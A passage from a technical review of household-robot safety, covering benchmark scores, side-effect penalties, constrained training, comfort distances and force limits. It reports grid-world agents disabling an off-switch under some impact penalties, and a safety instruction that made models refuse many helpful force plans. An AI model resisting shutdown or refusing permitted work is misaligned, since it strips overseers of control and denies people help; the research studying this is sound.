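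The placement term *p*<sub>*i*</sub> falls to 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a mug, ends up tilted more than 30 degrees from its original position. The handling term *h*<sub>*i*</sub> falls to 0 if the robot drops or mishandles an electrical device, a fragile object, a full container or cooked food. The terms *s*<sub>*j*</sub> cover *M* support objects, such as a table or a chopping board, which the robot uses but has no instruction to change. Each term starts at 1 and falls to 0 if the robot moves the object more than 10 centimetres or causes a hazard with it, for instance by knocking it to the floor.

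In one attempt at rearranging a kitchen, the robot had to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It put all three inside but dropped the mixer on the way and left the door open.

| Sub-goal | *g* | *p* | *h* | Counts towards Q | Counts towards sQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First appliance in cabinet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second appliance in cabinet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixer in cabinet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
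| Cabinet closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

One example is a lunchbox-packing attempt in which the robot met four of six sub-goals, left the box in place and dropped the chopping board. Q and sQ are both 4/6, or 0.67, because no sub-goal involves the board. seQ also scores the box and the board, so it is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 0.625.

The researchers reran both policies on 20 of the tasks. This table includes only violations involving the objects the robot had to handle.

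| Task | RLC: Q, then sQ | RLC: violations per attempt | Comet: Q, then sQ | Comet: violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring water | 0.233, 0.133 | 1.2 | 0.400, 0.267 | 0.6 |
| Rearrange kitchen | 0.275, 0.175 | 0.7 | 0.200, 0.050 | 1.2 |
| Cook bacon | 0.414, 0.414 | 0.3 | 0.057, 0.057 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.256, 0.239 | 0.53 | 0.192, 0.173 | 0.59 |

On average, sQ is only 7% lower than Q for RLC and 10% lower for Comet. These small differences understate the violations, because sQ deducts points only from sub-goals that the robot achieves. Comet averaged almost five violations per attempt at cooking bacon but lost no points for them because it had failed those sub-goals. Both policies also failed so often that they had few chances to do damage late in a task, and a more capable robot would have more.

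The weakness of seQ is that an idle robot earns points for every support object it leaves alone. RLC achieved none of the sub-goals for cooking cabbage and still scored 0.389, while a robot that never moved would have scored 0.556. To isolate the effect of damage, Rasouli and colleagues compare seQ with the value it would have if every support object had stayed safe. On average, violations lower seQ from 0.395 to 0.356 for RLC and from 0.338 to 0.304 for Comet. Using seQ as a training reward would give a clumsy robot an incentive not to attempt the task.

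Scores for a single task are also noisy. When the researchers repeated RLC's published evaluation, the results for three tasks differed by more than 27 percentage points. Q and sQ come from the same attempts, so the drop from Q to sQ is real, but the ranking of the two policies on one task could easily change if the evaluation were repeated.

### Why contact alone is a poor measure of harm

For household chores, Rasouli and colleagues measure safety by counting consequences, such as a fall or a displaced table, whether the cause was a collision, a bad grip or a careless movement. They reject other researchers' practice of measuring how often a robot collides with things it was not supposed to handle. A robot that picks a shirt off a bed may touch the mattress without harming it, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to move one jar to reach another.

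Their simulator can register only some consequences, though. It treats most objects as rigid, so they can't dent, and the scores cover only objects named in the task. A robot could scrape its arm along a wall without losing points. *OopsieVerse*, whose simulator does calculate damage, found that Nvidia's GR00T policy frequently damaged things even on tasks it usually completed. Another approach checks the order of events. *SafeStage* (2026) describes a benchmark, SafeManip, that turns each simulated attempt into a log of facts and tests the log against rules, such as when the robot may let go of an object.

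Contact is a more reasonable measure when a robot only has to cross a home, since it rarely needs to touch anything on the way. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six navigation policies on their benchmark, VLN-SAFE. The policies follow instructions such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table" in simulated copies of real buildings. A run counts as a success if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.

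Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included a collision. OmniNav succeeded most often, but it also had the highest share of successes with a collision. In the usual simulator setting, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and carries on, which helps to hide the problem. When Pham and colleagues made walls and furniture block the robot instead, OmniNav's success rate fell from 67.5% to 31.4%, and the other five policies lost between 11.7 and 28.3 percentage points.

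The collision signal doesn't measure force or damage. It only records that the simulator cut a movement short, so brushing a door frame counts the same as ramming a cabinet. But avoiding contact seems to interfere little with the task. The researchers added a guard that prevents a forward step if the depth cameras show an obstacle within 5 centimetres of where the robot would end up, or if the robot has already got stuck there. When walls blocked the robot, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the colliding steps and raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mostly by freeing robots that kept pushing at the same obstacle. When the robot could slide along walls, the guard left success rates about the same and made more of the successful runs free of contact. Nobody has tried it on a physical robot.

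### Side-effect penalties

Developers can use a better score to identify careless policies, but training has to use the same information to make a policy careful. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave undamaged, so researchers have looked for a general penalty.

The best-known example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), in which a robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in its way. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot has no reason to avoid the vase, and a slightly shorter route is enough reason to knock it over.

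Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general remedy as

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the task reward, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far the two differ and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. They use a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot can reach the far side of the room without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

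Their measure of difference, relative reachability, depends on what the robot can no longer bring about:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all |*S*| possible states *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) describes how easily the robot can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't, or somewhere in between if the designer also wants to count steps. Once a vase is broken, the robot can't get to any state in which the vase is whole.

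A simple case shows how this behaves. Suppose the only things that can change for good are a few vases and eggs, each either whole or broken. Breaking one object puts half of all states out of reach, so *d* is 0.5. Breaking a second loses half of the remainder, and *d* rises to 0.75. For *k* broken objects,

*d* = 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for completing any task, the detour around the vase reduces that reward by 0.05, and *β* is 1. The robot takes the detour, because breaking the vase would carry a penalty of 0.5. It makes a three-egg omelette, because the penalty of 0.875 is less than the reward. But it also breaks the vase whenever that is the only way to finish a task, and by the eighth vase the extra penalty is only 0.004. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, which could correct this, but somebody would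 have to supply the weights.

### What to compare the home with

The choice of baseline causes most of the known failures. Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show them.

| Baseline *s*′ | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The home as it was when the robot started | The robot prevents other people's changes. It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before the diner can eat it. |
| The home as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own good work. It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt. |
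| The home as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot overlooks delayed harm, such as placing a vase on a moving belt, unless it also predicts what happens next. |

With the last of these baselines and a prediction of what follows, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in all three of the main test worlds. A problem remains because the researchers define "doing nothing" as having the same effect as switching the robot off. In their example, a car on a winding road would crash without steering, so a penalty based on inaction ignores coffee spilled in the car. Similarly, a humanoid carrying a glass would fall and break it if someone switched the robot off, so the comparison does not penalise dropping the glass.

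The exact calculation is also far too large for a home, because it compares every pair of states. Even thirty objects with ten possible places each have 10<sup>30</sup> arrangements.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the robot could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot some extra goals that it never has to pursue. *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that the robot could still earn for extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The reward becomes

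*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

Suppose the robot could earn 10, 8 and 2 for three extra goals if it did nothing, and breaking a vase would reduce the 8 to 5. The penalty is then 3/20 of *λ*, or 0.10 at the researchers' default *λ* of 0.67.

The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in one of the test worlds. An action that wrecks something or traps the robot makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including some that the designer cares about but forgot to mention.

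The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that the robot would not benefit from stopping people from switching it off. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only losses, agents using some versions of both measures disabled an off-switch. The disadvantage for housework is that the formula also penalises useful changes, such as clearing a blocked hallway, because they make many goals easier to achieve.

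Penalties can also miss delayed effects. An agent using the simplest version of Turner and colleagues' method also disabled the off-switch, because doing so two steps before the shutdown changed almost nothing within a single step. Turner and colleagues suggest simulating several steps ahead.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a set of larger test worlds, noted that both kinds of penalty needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used attainable utility preservation to avoid many side effects on four SafeLife tasks, with only one random extra goal. This partly answered the objection about scale, but SafeLife's worlds are patterns of cells on a grid, where nothing has weight or friction.

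### What a tidy room already shows

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, object that such penalties discourage all irreversible effects, including the ones people want. They propose that a robot infer what the owners value from the state of their home. If a vase has stood intact beside a busy path for months, people have presumably been taking care not to knock it over.

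Their method assumes that the owner acted roughly in line with an unknown reward *θ*, and looks for the *θ* that makes the observed room *s*<sub>0</sub> most probable:

maximise over *θ* the sum of *p*(history | *θ*) over all histories that end in *s*<sub>0</sub>

The robot then adds this reward to the one for its task. For example, suppose that people who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it each day. The chance of it surviving 30 days would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. Careful people would almost certainly still have it, so finding the vase intact multiplies the robot's odds that they care about it by about 24.

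In small grid worlds, a robot using the method avoided the vase and also learned that some changes were welcome. In one test with a battery-powered toy train, the robot inferred from the state of the room that someone had already used a battery to keep the train running, so it put in the next one, although its task reward was only for reaching a door. Under the two impact penalties in the comparison, replacing the battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop.

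The method fails where the owner had no opportunity to do damage. A vase in a corner that nobody passes survives whether or not anyone cares about it, so the robot learns nothing from its survival. In Shah and colleagues' test, the robot walked straight through such a vase. People keep many of the things they value most in such places, on high shelves or in closed cabinets. The method can also mistake a stain that the owner hates but has not managed to remove for one that the owner accepts.

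Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to interfere with other people's changes, because it treats the starting state as desirable. Shah and colleagues' test with a moving train partly answers this concern. Their robot let the train run, while a robot penalised for any change broke the train to keep it in one place. But the train runs in a loop, and the tests did not include a person eating the sushi. The method also relied on a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the list with learned features and simulated backwards from the observed room, but concluded that observing the room can't completely replace other sources of information about the reward.

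### Capping the expected damage

Constrained learning leaves the question of what counts as damage to the designer. Instead of one reward, the robot gets a task reward *r* and a separate cost *c* for damage, and training solves

maximise the expected total of *r*, subject to the expected total of *c* ≤ *b*

where *b* is a cap. The usual solution introduces a price *λ* for damage:

maximise over the policy, and minimise over *λ* ≥ 0: reward − *λ* × (cost − *b*)

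Training raises the penalty weight while the policy exceeds the damage cap and lowers it when the policy is well below the cap. In the earlier grip-force example, a designer had to guess the right penalty per newton. Here the designer chooses how much damage is acceptable, and training finds the penalty weight.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, were the first to apply this systematically to VLAs. They built simulated homes with five kinds of hazard:

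- tight corners where a robot gets stuck
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile objects standing close together
- objects balanced on an edge
- dangerous equipment such as a lit stove

A violation counts as 1 point, and some kinds count as 1 point for every step they last. The researchers compared their method with FLaRe, which trains on task reward alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts these points from the reward.

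| Training | Find an object: success, cost | Pick it up: success, cost | Find and fetch it: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with cost subtracted | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA's total cost was 83.6% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. On impossible tasks, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept bumping into things. The researchers also ran the policy on a physical two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles while picking things up, but they report no success or collision rates.

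The remaining cost of 8.1 for fetching an object reflects the cap that Zhang and colleagues chose. They set it at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached, so it was based on the damage a careless robot does rather than on what a household would tolerate.

A cap on expected damage also allows rare disasters. If the cap *b* is 1, a robot that does no damage in 99 runs and 100 points of damage in the next stays within the cap. *VLSA* (2025) similarly criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, with nothing to enforce a limit while the robot is working. It adds a separate layer to do this, much like the filters described earlier.

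Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, change the training itself. They estimate, for each situation, the worst moment that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can:

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of min over time of *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *ℓ*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *ℓ* is a safety margin that turns negative when something goes wrong, and *γ*, just below 1, gives later moments less weight. When a glass is sliding off a tray and nothing can save it, *V* is negative even though the glass is still whole. During training, only the task reward counts if the robot's next action leaves a safe way to continue; otherwise, only getting back to safety counts. A vision-language model supplies *ℓ* by rating each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

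Across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA had 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average, and its success rate was 13 points higher. Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if it has no violations. By that standard, SafeVLA fetched the object in 34% of runs and ShieldVLA in 49%. Zhang and colleagues reported 63.7% for SafeVLA without that condition, which suggests that nearly half of its successful fetches involved some violation, although the two evaluations may differ in other ways. ShieldVLA still averaged a cost of 5.5 per fetch. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the cap but trains the policy inside a model that predicts video of what each action would lead to, so the robot can make harmful mistakes in the predicted video.

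### Moving a chair without scratching the floor

Suppose a chair blocks a door that the robot has to open. Nearly everyone would accept the robot moving the chair but object if it scratched a wooden floor by dragging it. The approaches treat these two changes very differently.

| Approach | Moving the chair | Scratching the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| seQ | Violation beyond 10 cm, if the task lists the chair as a support object | Ignores it |
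| VLN-SAFE | Counts pushing it as a collision | Ignores it |
| Relative reachability | Little or no penalty, since the robot can put it back | Penalty, if the robot's model of the world includes scratches |
| Attainable utility preservation | Small penalty | Depends on whether the extra goals involve the floor's appearance |
| Preferences from the room | Allows it, if the room suggests that people move chairs | Penalty, if the floor is still smooth after years of use |
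| Constrained learning | Free, if the designer sets no cost | Cost, if the designer sets one |

seQ can get both changes wrong. Relative reachability comes closest to the right answer without anyone telling it about floors, because a moved chair is reversible and a scratch is not. However, it considers what the robot can reverse, not what the residents can. If the robot leaves the chair in a dark hallway, it can fetch it back at any time and so pays no penalty, while a resident with a walking frame is stuck behind it.

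Constrained learning handles the case correctly only because a person has already decided which change matters, which a later section on human feedback discusses. It also needs a way to detect the scratch. The rigid floors in most simulators don't scratch, and a real robot's camera can easily miss a fine scratch from a metre away, as the section on sensing explained. A designer could instead constrain dragging. The robot can detect dragging more easily, from the force on its arm and the scraping sound, and can avoid it by lifting the chair.

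The cap then has to be extremely low. A robot that does 20 chores a day does 7,300 a year, so an owner who would tolerate one scratch a year needs an average of no more than 0.00014 scratches per chore. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets that standard, a developer would need to run about 22,000 test chores without a scratch. The navigation and manipulation tests above used at most a few thousand runs per policy.

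## Adjusting behaviour to the people and objects nearby

While it works, a household robot has to judge the people and objects around it and set limits accordingly on its speed, its force, how close it comes and what contact it may make. An allowance of one scratch a year doesn't determine these limits, such as how close the robot may pass to someone in the hallway. Some of the limits prevent injury, while others only prevent discomfort.

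### Passing and overtaking

People feel more comfortable the further away a passing robot stays, but only up to a point. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, asked 32 people aged 19 to 81 to walk along a corridor towards Pepper, a humanoid on wheels that drove at 0.35 metres per second. Pepper passed them at nine distances from 50 to 130 centimetres, measured between the centres of robot and person. On a scale from 1 to 7, comfort averaged 4.12 at 50 centimetres and 6.65 at 110, with little change beyond 90. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings:

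*C* = 1 + *a*(1 − exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²))

Here *C* is comfort, *d* is the distance and *a* is 5.71. The width *σ* was 44 centimetres when the robot came closer from one trial to the next, and about 34 when it moved further away. A value halfway between, 39 centimetres, fits the overall averages well. Solving for *d* turns a comfort target into a distance limit:

*d* = *σ* √(2 ln(*a* / (*a* + 1 − *C*)))

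The robot has to stay 61 centimetres away for a rating of 5, 80 for a 6 and 100 for a 6.5. At 80 centimetres, the gap between the two bodies is about 36 centimetres, and many hallways are too narrow for that. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, Pepper and a person would have about 2 centimetres to spare, so the robot should wait in a doorway instead.

In a second experiment, an industrial robot 1.2 metres tall passed 21 younger adults at up to 1.7 metres per second, and their comfort generally fell as its speed rose. But at distances above 80 centimetres, they preferred 0.8 metres per second to 0.35. They may have disliked waiting for the slow robot, or not understood why it was so slow.

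People were less comfortable when the robot overtook them from behind (average rating 4.55) than when it passed them head-on (5.51). The head-on average includes two slow speeds that the overtaking trials lacked, but overtaking also scored lower at matching speeds. Neggers and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, since people can see where a robot in front of them is heading but can only hear one behind them. A robot that moves silently to let a child sleep could therefore startle an adult it overtakes in the hallway.

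Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, analysed recordings of robots in public spaces in Europe, North America and Asia. Where there was room, pedestrians left about 23 centimetres more space around a moving robot than around each other, and the space grew with the robot's speed. In denser crowds the difference shrank to about 5 centimetres, probably because people had less room rather than because they were more at ease. A robot in a small kitchen therefore shouldn't assume that someone standing close to it is comfortable.

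### Touch, warnings and handovers

In an experiment with 56 students, a robot called Cody wiped each person's forearm with a towel, pressing with about 2.4 newtons. Cody told half of them that it was cleaning their arm and gave the others a comforting message. The movement was the same for both groups, but 10 of the 28 people who heard the comforting message would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with 1 of the 28 who were told it was cleaning.

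Cody spoke to half the students before touching them and to the rest afterwards. Those who heard it speak first reported being more tense. This is weak evidence against warnings, because the voice itself may have startled people, and the arm took about 7 seconds to arrive, which was already a warning. Also, half of the messages given before the touch were comforting ones that didn't mention touching.

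Older people may respond differently. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) describes a trial in which 24 healthy older adults walked 10 metres beside a TIAGo Pro robot. They walked without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, or resting a forearm on its arm. Skin conductance readings suggested slightly less stress without contact. But the robot's warm surface touched the electrodes in two of the contact conditions, which may have affected the measurements.

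Unlike the robot in the ContactRL trials, which took objects from people, a robot that hands over an object has to let go at the right moment. The glass of water from an earlier section weighs 5.4 newtons in total, and the load on the robot's wrist falls from that towards zero as the person lifts the glass. If the gripper opens after the load has fallen by 1 newton, a slight bump could make the robot drop the glass, but if it stays closed until the load reaches zero, the person has to tug.

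A better method is to reduce the grip force in proportion to the load. At the friction assumed earlier, each finger must apply 5.4 newtons at first and 2.7 once the person has taken half the weight. The load also falls if the glass comes to rest on the edge of a table, so the robot should check that a hand is around the glass before letting go.

### Why comfort does not show that a robot is safe

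*Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* distinguishes physical safety, which means preventing harm, from perceived safety, which depends on how people see the robot. A robot can have one without the other. In the corridor experiments, people were fairly comfortable with a robot passing at 0.8 metres per second, but an earlier section showed that a walking humanoid of average weight reaches ISO's limit for a shin at about 0.22 metres per second. Some people didn't want Cody to touch them, even though its touch was far too light to hurt anyone.

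A robot therefore needs both kinds of limit and should obey whichever is stricter at the time. Comfort ratings can justify slowing down further, but not exceeding a limit that prevents injury.

### E²-CARE: from a scene to a set of limits

A safe distance also depends on what the robot is holding. A knife that points at someone is dangerous, while the same knife in the same place may be harmless if it points away. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, built a system around this idea. They presented E²-CARE in June 2026 for feeding, bathing, grooming and preparing meals. It works as follows:

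1. Cameras record the scene with depth, and existing image models find and outline the objects. The system builds a map of rooms, objects and people, with links such as "next to" or "inside". The robot's own base, arm and current tool go into the same map.
2. A language model removes whatever is irrelevant to the task. A conventional planner then chooses a sequence of skills, such as driving to the table or cutting.
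3. Each skill comes with hard limits that the developers set in advance. While cutting, for instance, the robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from any person.
4. The language model reads the task, the user's wishes and the map, and writes soft limits. Each one names a part of the robot, a person or object, a quantity, a rule and a number. The quantity can be distance, region, orientation or speed. If someone is watching television while the robot feeds them, the arm should stay out of their line of sight and move at no more than 0.1 metres per second.
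5. A filter of the kind described earlier applies the limits to each movement command.

The filter treats the two kinds of limit differently. Write *u* for the command it sends to the arm and *u*<sub>skill</sub> for the one the skill asked for. The filter solves

minimise |*u* − *u*<sub>skill</sub>|² + Σ *s*<sub>*i*</sub>²

subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* for each hard limit, and d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* − *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for soft limit *i*

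where *h* is the remaining margin and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the robot relaxes soft limit *i*. Relaxing a soft limit carries a cost, but a hard limit allows no slack. For the 10-centimetre rule, *h* is the distance to the person minus 0.10 metres. If *α* were 2 per second, the arm could approach at 0.4 metres per second from 30 centimetres away, but only at 0.1 from 15 centimetres. The distance limit thus also acts as a speed limit.

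This guarantee doesn't account for the person's movement. The rate d*h*/d*t* in the equations includes only the robot's movement, so a person who suddenly leans in can use up the margin before the arm retreats. The list of quantities also leaves out force. When the robot puts food in someone's mouth, it switches to a compliant controller and stops if the force passes a preset threshold, so the language model never decides how hard the robot presses.

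The system also writes new limits only once per skill, and building the map, pruning it and writing the limits take about 5 seconds in total. A separate detector looks for people about every 4 milliseconds, but if somebody puts a hot pan on the table halfway through a skill, the robot may not allow for it until the next skill.

Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds. Given a perfect map, the language model found 89% to 95% of the limits that human annotators considered right, depending on the task. The table shows how much of the time a Kinova Gen3 arm satisfied every limit at once.

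| Situation | E²-CARE | E²-CARE with perfect perception | Same skills without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 96% | 100% | 35% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 83% | 89% | 31% |
| Combing someone's hair while they talk | 85% | 96% | 33% |
| Bathing someone in bed | 66% | 74% | 42% |

The limits clearly change the robot's behaviour. But while bathing someone in bed, it broke at least one limit a third of the time, and perfect perception reduced that rate by less than a quarter. Some of the broken limits will have been soft ones, which the robot is allowed to break. On two arms with a more restricted range of movement, the overall figure fell to about 55%.

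The researchers then tested the system with a Kinova Gen3 and a Franka Panda, which each fed participants at a shared dining table. The Kinova also prepared food beside them. Each scenario had five participants, aged 20 to 26, who rated perceived safety, appropriateness and satisfaction from 1 to 7. At the dining table, participants tried the robot with and without the situation-dependent limits, in varying order. They rated it significantly higher on all three measures with the limits, and appropriateness improved most.

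Ratings were also high for cooking, where the robot turned its knife away as people approached. For safety, nobody tried the knife without the limits, so there are no ratings to compare these with. The dining result is encouraging but comes from only five people. Even if they had no real preference, all five would favour the same version one time in 16. None of them was elderly, although the system is meant for people who need care.

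### IMPACT: choosing what to brush against

When a robot has to push something aside on a crowded shelf, it should choose a teddy bear rather than a wine glass. *IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, GPT-4o, to make this choice. The model receives a photo in which the objects are outlined and numbered, and scores each one from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that tolerate contact badly. The robot may push objects that score 5 or less. In one scene, the bear scored 3 and the wine glass scored 8.

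The object's own score isn't enough, because the bear might slide into the glass. At each possible point of contact, the system therefore samples several pushes and checks where the object would end up. It combines the results into a safety value *f* between 0 and 1, and the cost of pushing there is

cost = *α* × object score + (1 − *α*) × (10 − 10*f*)

When *α* is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 for pushing the bear into open space (*f* = 1) and 5.5 for pushing it towards the glass (*f* = 0.2). A planner then searches for the sequence of moves, rotations and pushes that reaches the target with the lowest total penalty.

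| Planner, in 20 simulated scenes | Success |
|---|---|
| No contact allowed | 16% |
| Contact allowed, all objects scored 0 | 65% |
| IMPACT | 74% |

All three use the same search method. Most of the improvement came from allowing contact at all, and using the model's scores for the objects added 9 points. That comparison slightly favours IMPACT, because a run counts as successful only if the model's scores for the touched objects add up to less than 10. However, 25 people who compared videos without knowing which method produced them also preferred IMPACT in more scenes.

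On a real robot arm, IMPACT succeeded in 61% of trials. A rival method that needs a person to specify which objects it may touch succeeded in 49% with familiar objects and 40% with new ones. Sometimes the gripper got stuck on an object or hit a bottle while turning, and sometimes the model's scores didn't match people's preferences. Ling and colleagues didn't measure force, and a fragile object could slide up to 10 centimetres without the run counting as a failure.

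IMPACT follows its chosen path without observing the scene again. *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses this limitation for wheeled robots by carrying the vision language model's output from one camera frame to the next as the robot moves.

A robot can learn things by touch that a photo doesn't show. *A Tactile-based Interactive Motion Planner for Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes an arm with electronic skin that moves forward at 1 to 7 centimetres per second. It first touches objects with about 1 newton of force and works out from their response how they will move. In a cabinet with no contact-free path, this gave the arm 37.5% more room. A household robot could use a model's score to decide which object to try first, then touch it lightly to find out whether the vase is full.

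### Registering danger without avoiding it

These systems put the judgement outside the policy. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, October 2026) tested whether VLAs, which have already learned from a great many images, can spot danger and react by themselves. It used three VLAs and 1,506 videos of household robots causing accidents, and showed the models single frames, always with the instruction "complete the household task".

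To see whether the danger registered, they measured how a model's internal values changed from one frame to the next, compared with the calm part of the videos:

*Q* = √( Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*δ*<sub>*j*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*j*</sub>)² / *σ*<sub>*j*</sub>² )

Here *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the change in internal value *j*, and *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> and *σ*<sub>*j*</sub> are the mean and spread of that change in calm frames. *Q* peaked when harm became visible, mainly in the parts of the models that process images and language. The part that generates movements responded less.

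However, accidents also cause sudden movement on screen. When the researchers compared frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change, the difference shrank to about a third. Much of the signal was therefore a response to movement rather than danger.

To test the actions, they recreated the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator and checked which way each model moved first. The first movements of GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA were mostly towards the danger in both sets of videos. X-VLA's were mostly towards the danger in one set and showed no clear direction in the other.

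This doesn't mean that danger attracts the models. Vo and Phung had no calm scenes for comparison, and a robot normally reaches for the objects in its task, which are often the ones involved in the accident. Moving towards danger can also be right, for example to turn off a stove. The 981 usable scenes exclude most scenes in which a person gets hurt. Still, the results give no sign of a reflex to pull back, so a developer can't assume that a policy that registers danger will act on it.

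### When a safety instruction blocks help

A developer might tell a model not to hurt anyone. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), Xie, Rice and Correll of the University of Colorado Boulder tested the drawbacks of this approach. They asked three general-purpose models to plan forces for a robot arm next to a person. Some tasks would injure the person and others would help, such as massaging a neck or setting a dislocated wrist. The researchers then added a short instruction never to injure a human being.

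| Type of plan | Harmful, without and with the instruction | Helpful, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes and twists | 53%, 19% | 50%, 38% |
| Grasps | 67%, 1.7% | 91%, 45% |

The figures are the share of requests for which a model produced a plan that used more than minimal force. No robot carried out the plans, so a "helpful" plan might not be helpful in practice.

Harmful requests are presumably rare in most homes. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, the instruction would block about 350 helpful pushes for each harmful one it prevented. That could still be worth it if the injury were serious, but a person who needs help every day would soon notice the refusals.

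The trade-off isn't inevitable. With the instruction, harmful grasps nearly disappeared across all three models, and GPT 4.1 Mini still planned every helpful one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, went from planning 73% of helpful grasps to none. All three models are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

### Fixed limits and judged limits

Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that a robot's safety shouldn't depend on its AI being right. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. The errors above support his argument. When a language model finds 90% of the right limits, its developers still can't know in advance which ones it will miss.

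But fixed limits differ in how much they depend on the robot's understanding.

| Limit | What the robot has to get right | What the limit can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motors, padding, a low top speed | Nothing about the scene | Distinguish a stuck drawer from a trapped arm |
| A zone around each person | Where the people are | Permit feeding or washing |
| A maximum force for each body part | Which part it is touching | Distinguish a massage from an assault at the same force |
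| Limits written by a language model | What is going on | Guarantee anything if the model misreads the scene |

Even a fixed-size no-entry zone fails if the camera misses a child under a blanket. Only limits built into the hardware or motor controller work without perception.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they can make a robot useless for care. A robot that keeps its arms out of a zone around people can't wash, dress or feed anyone. Xie and colleagues point to night-time care of elderly people, where adjusting someone's wrist or neck is common and takes force.

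Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, limit force during contact instead of forbidding contact. They asked 98 people, many with disabilities or limited mobility, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch, dividing the body into 37 regions. They then set each region's limit as

*F*<sub>max</sub> = 0.7 × *F*<sub>pain</sub> × *S*

where *F*<sub>pain</sub> is the pain limit and *S* is how often people chose that region, relative to the most popular one. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose the region half as often as the most popular one, the robot may press with 35 newtons. One weakness is that *S* measures whether people want a touch, not how firm it should be. A region that hardly anyone chose gets a limit near zero, even if it needs washing.

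A robot may also touch someone in several places at once, and easing off one can increase the force on another. This can happen when it reaches across a person to wash an arm and its forearm presses on their shoulder and torso. PrioriTouch ranks the contacts and deals with the most important first. In a bed-bathing trial, seven of eight participants preferred it to a method that always dealt with the largest excess force first. None of the eight had visible mobility problems, so the trial didn't include the people who would need the robot most.

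Fixed and judged limits can work together if judgement is only allowed to tighten the fixed limit:

permitted force = min(*F*<sub>fixed</sub>, *F*<sub>judged</sub>)

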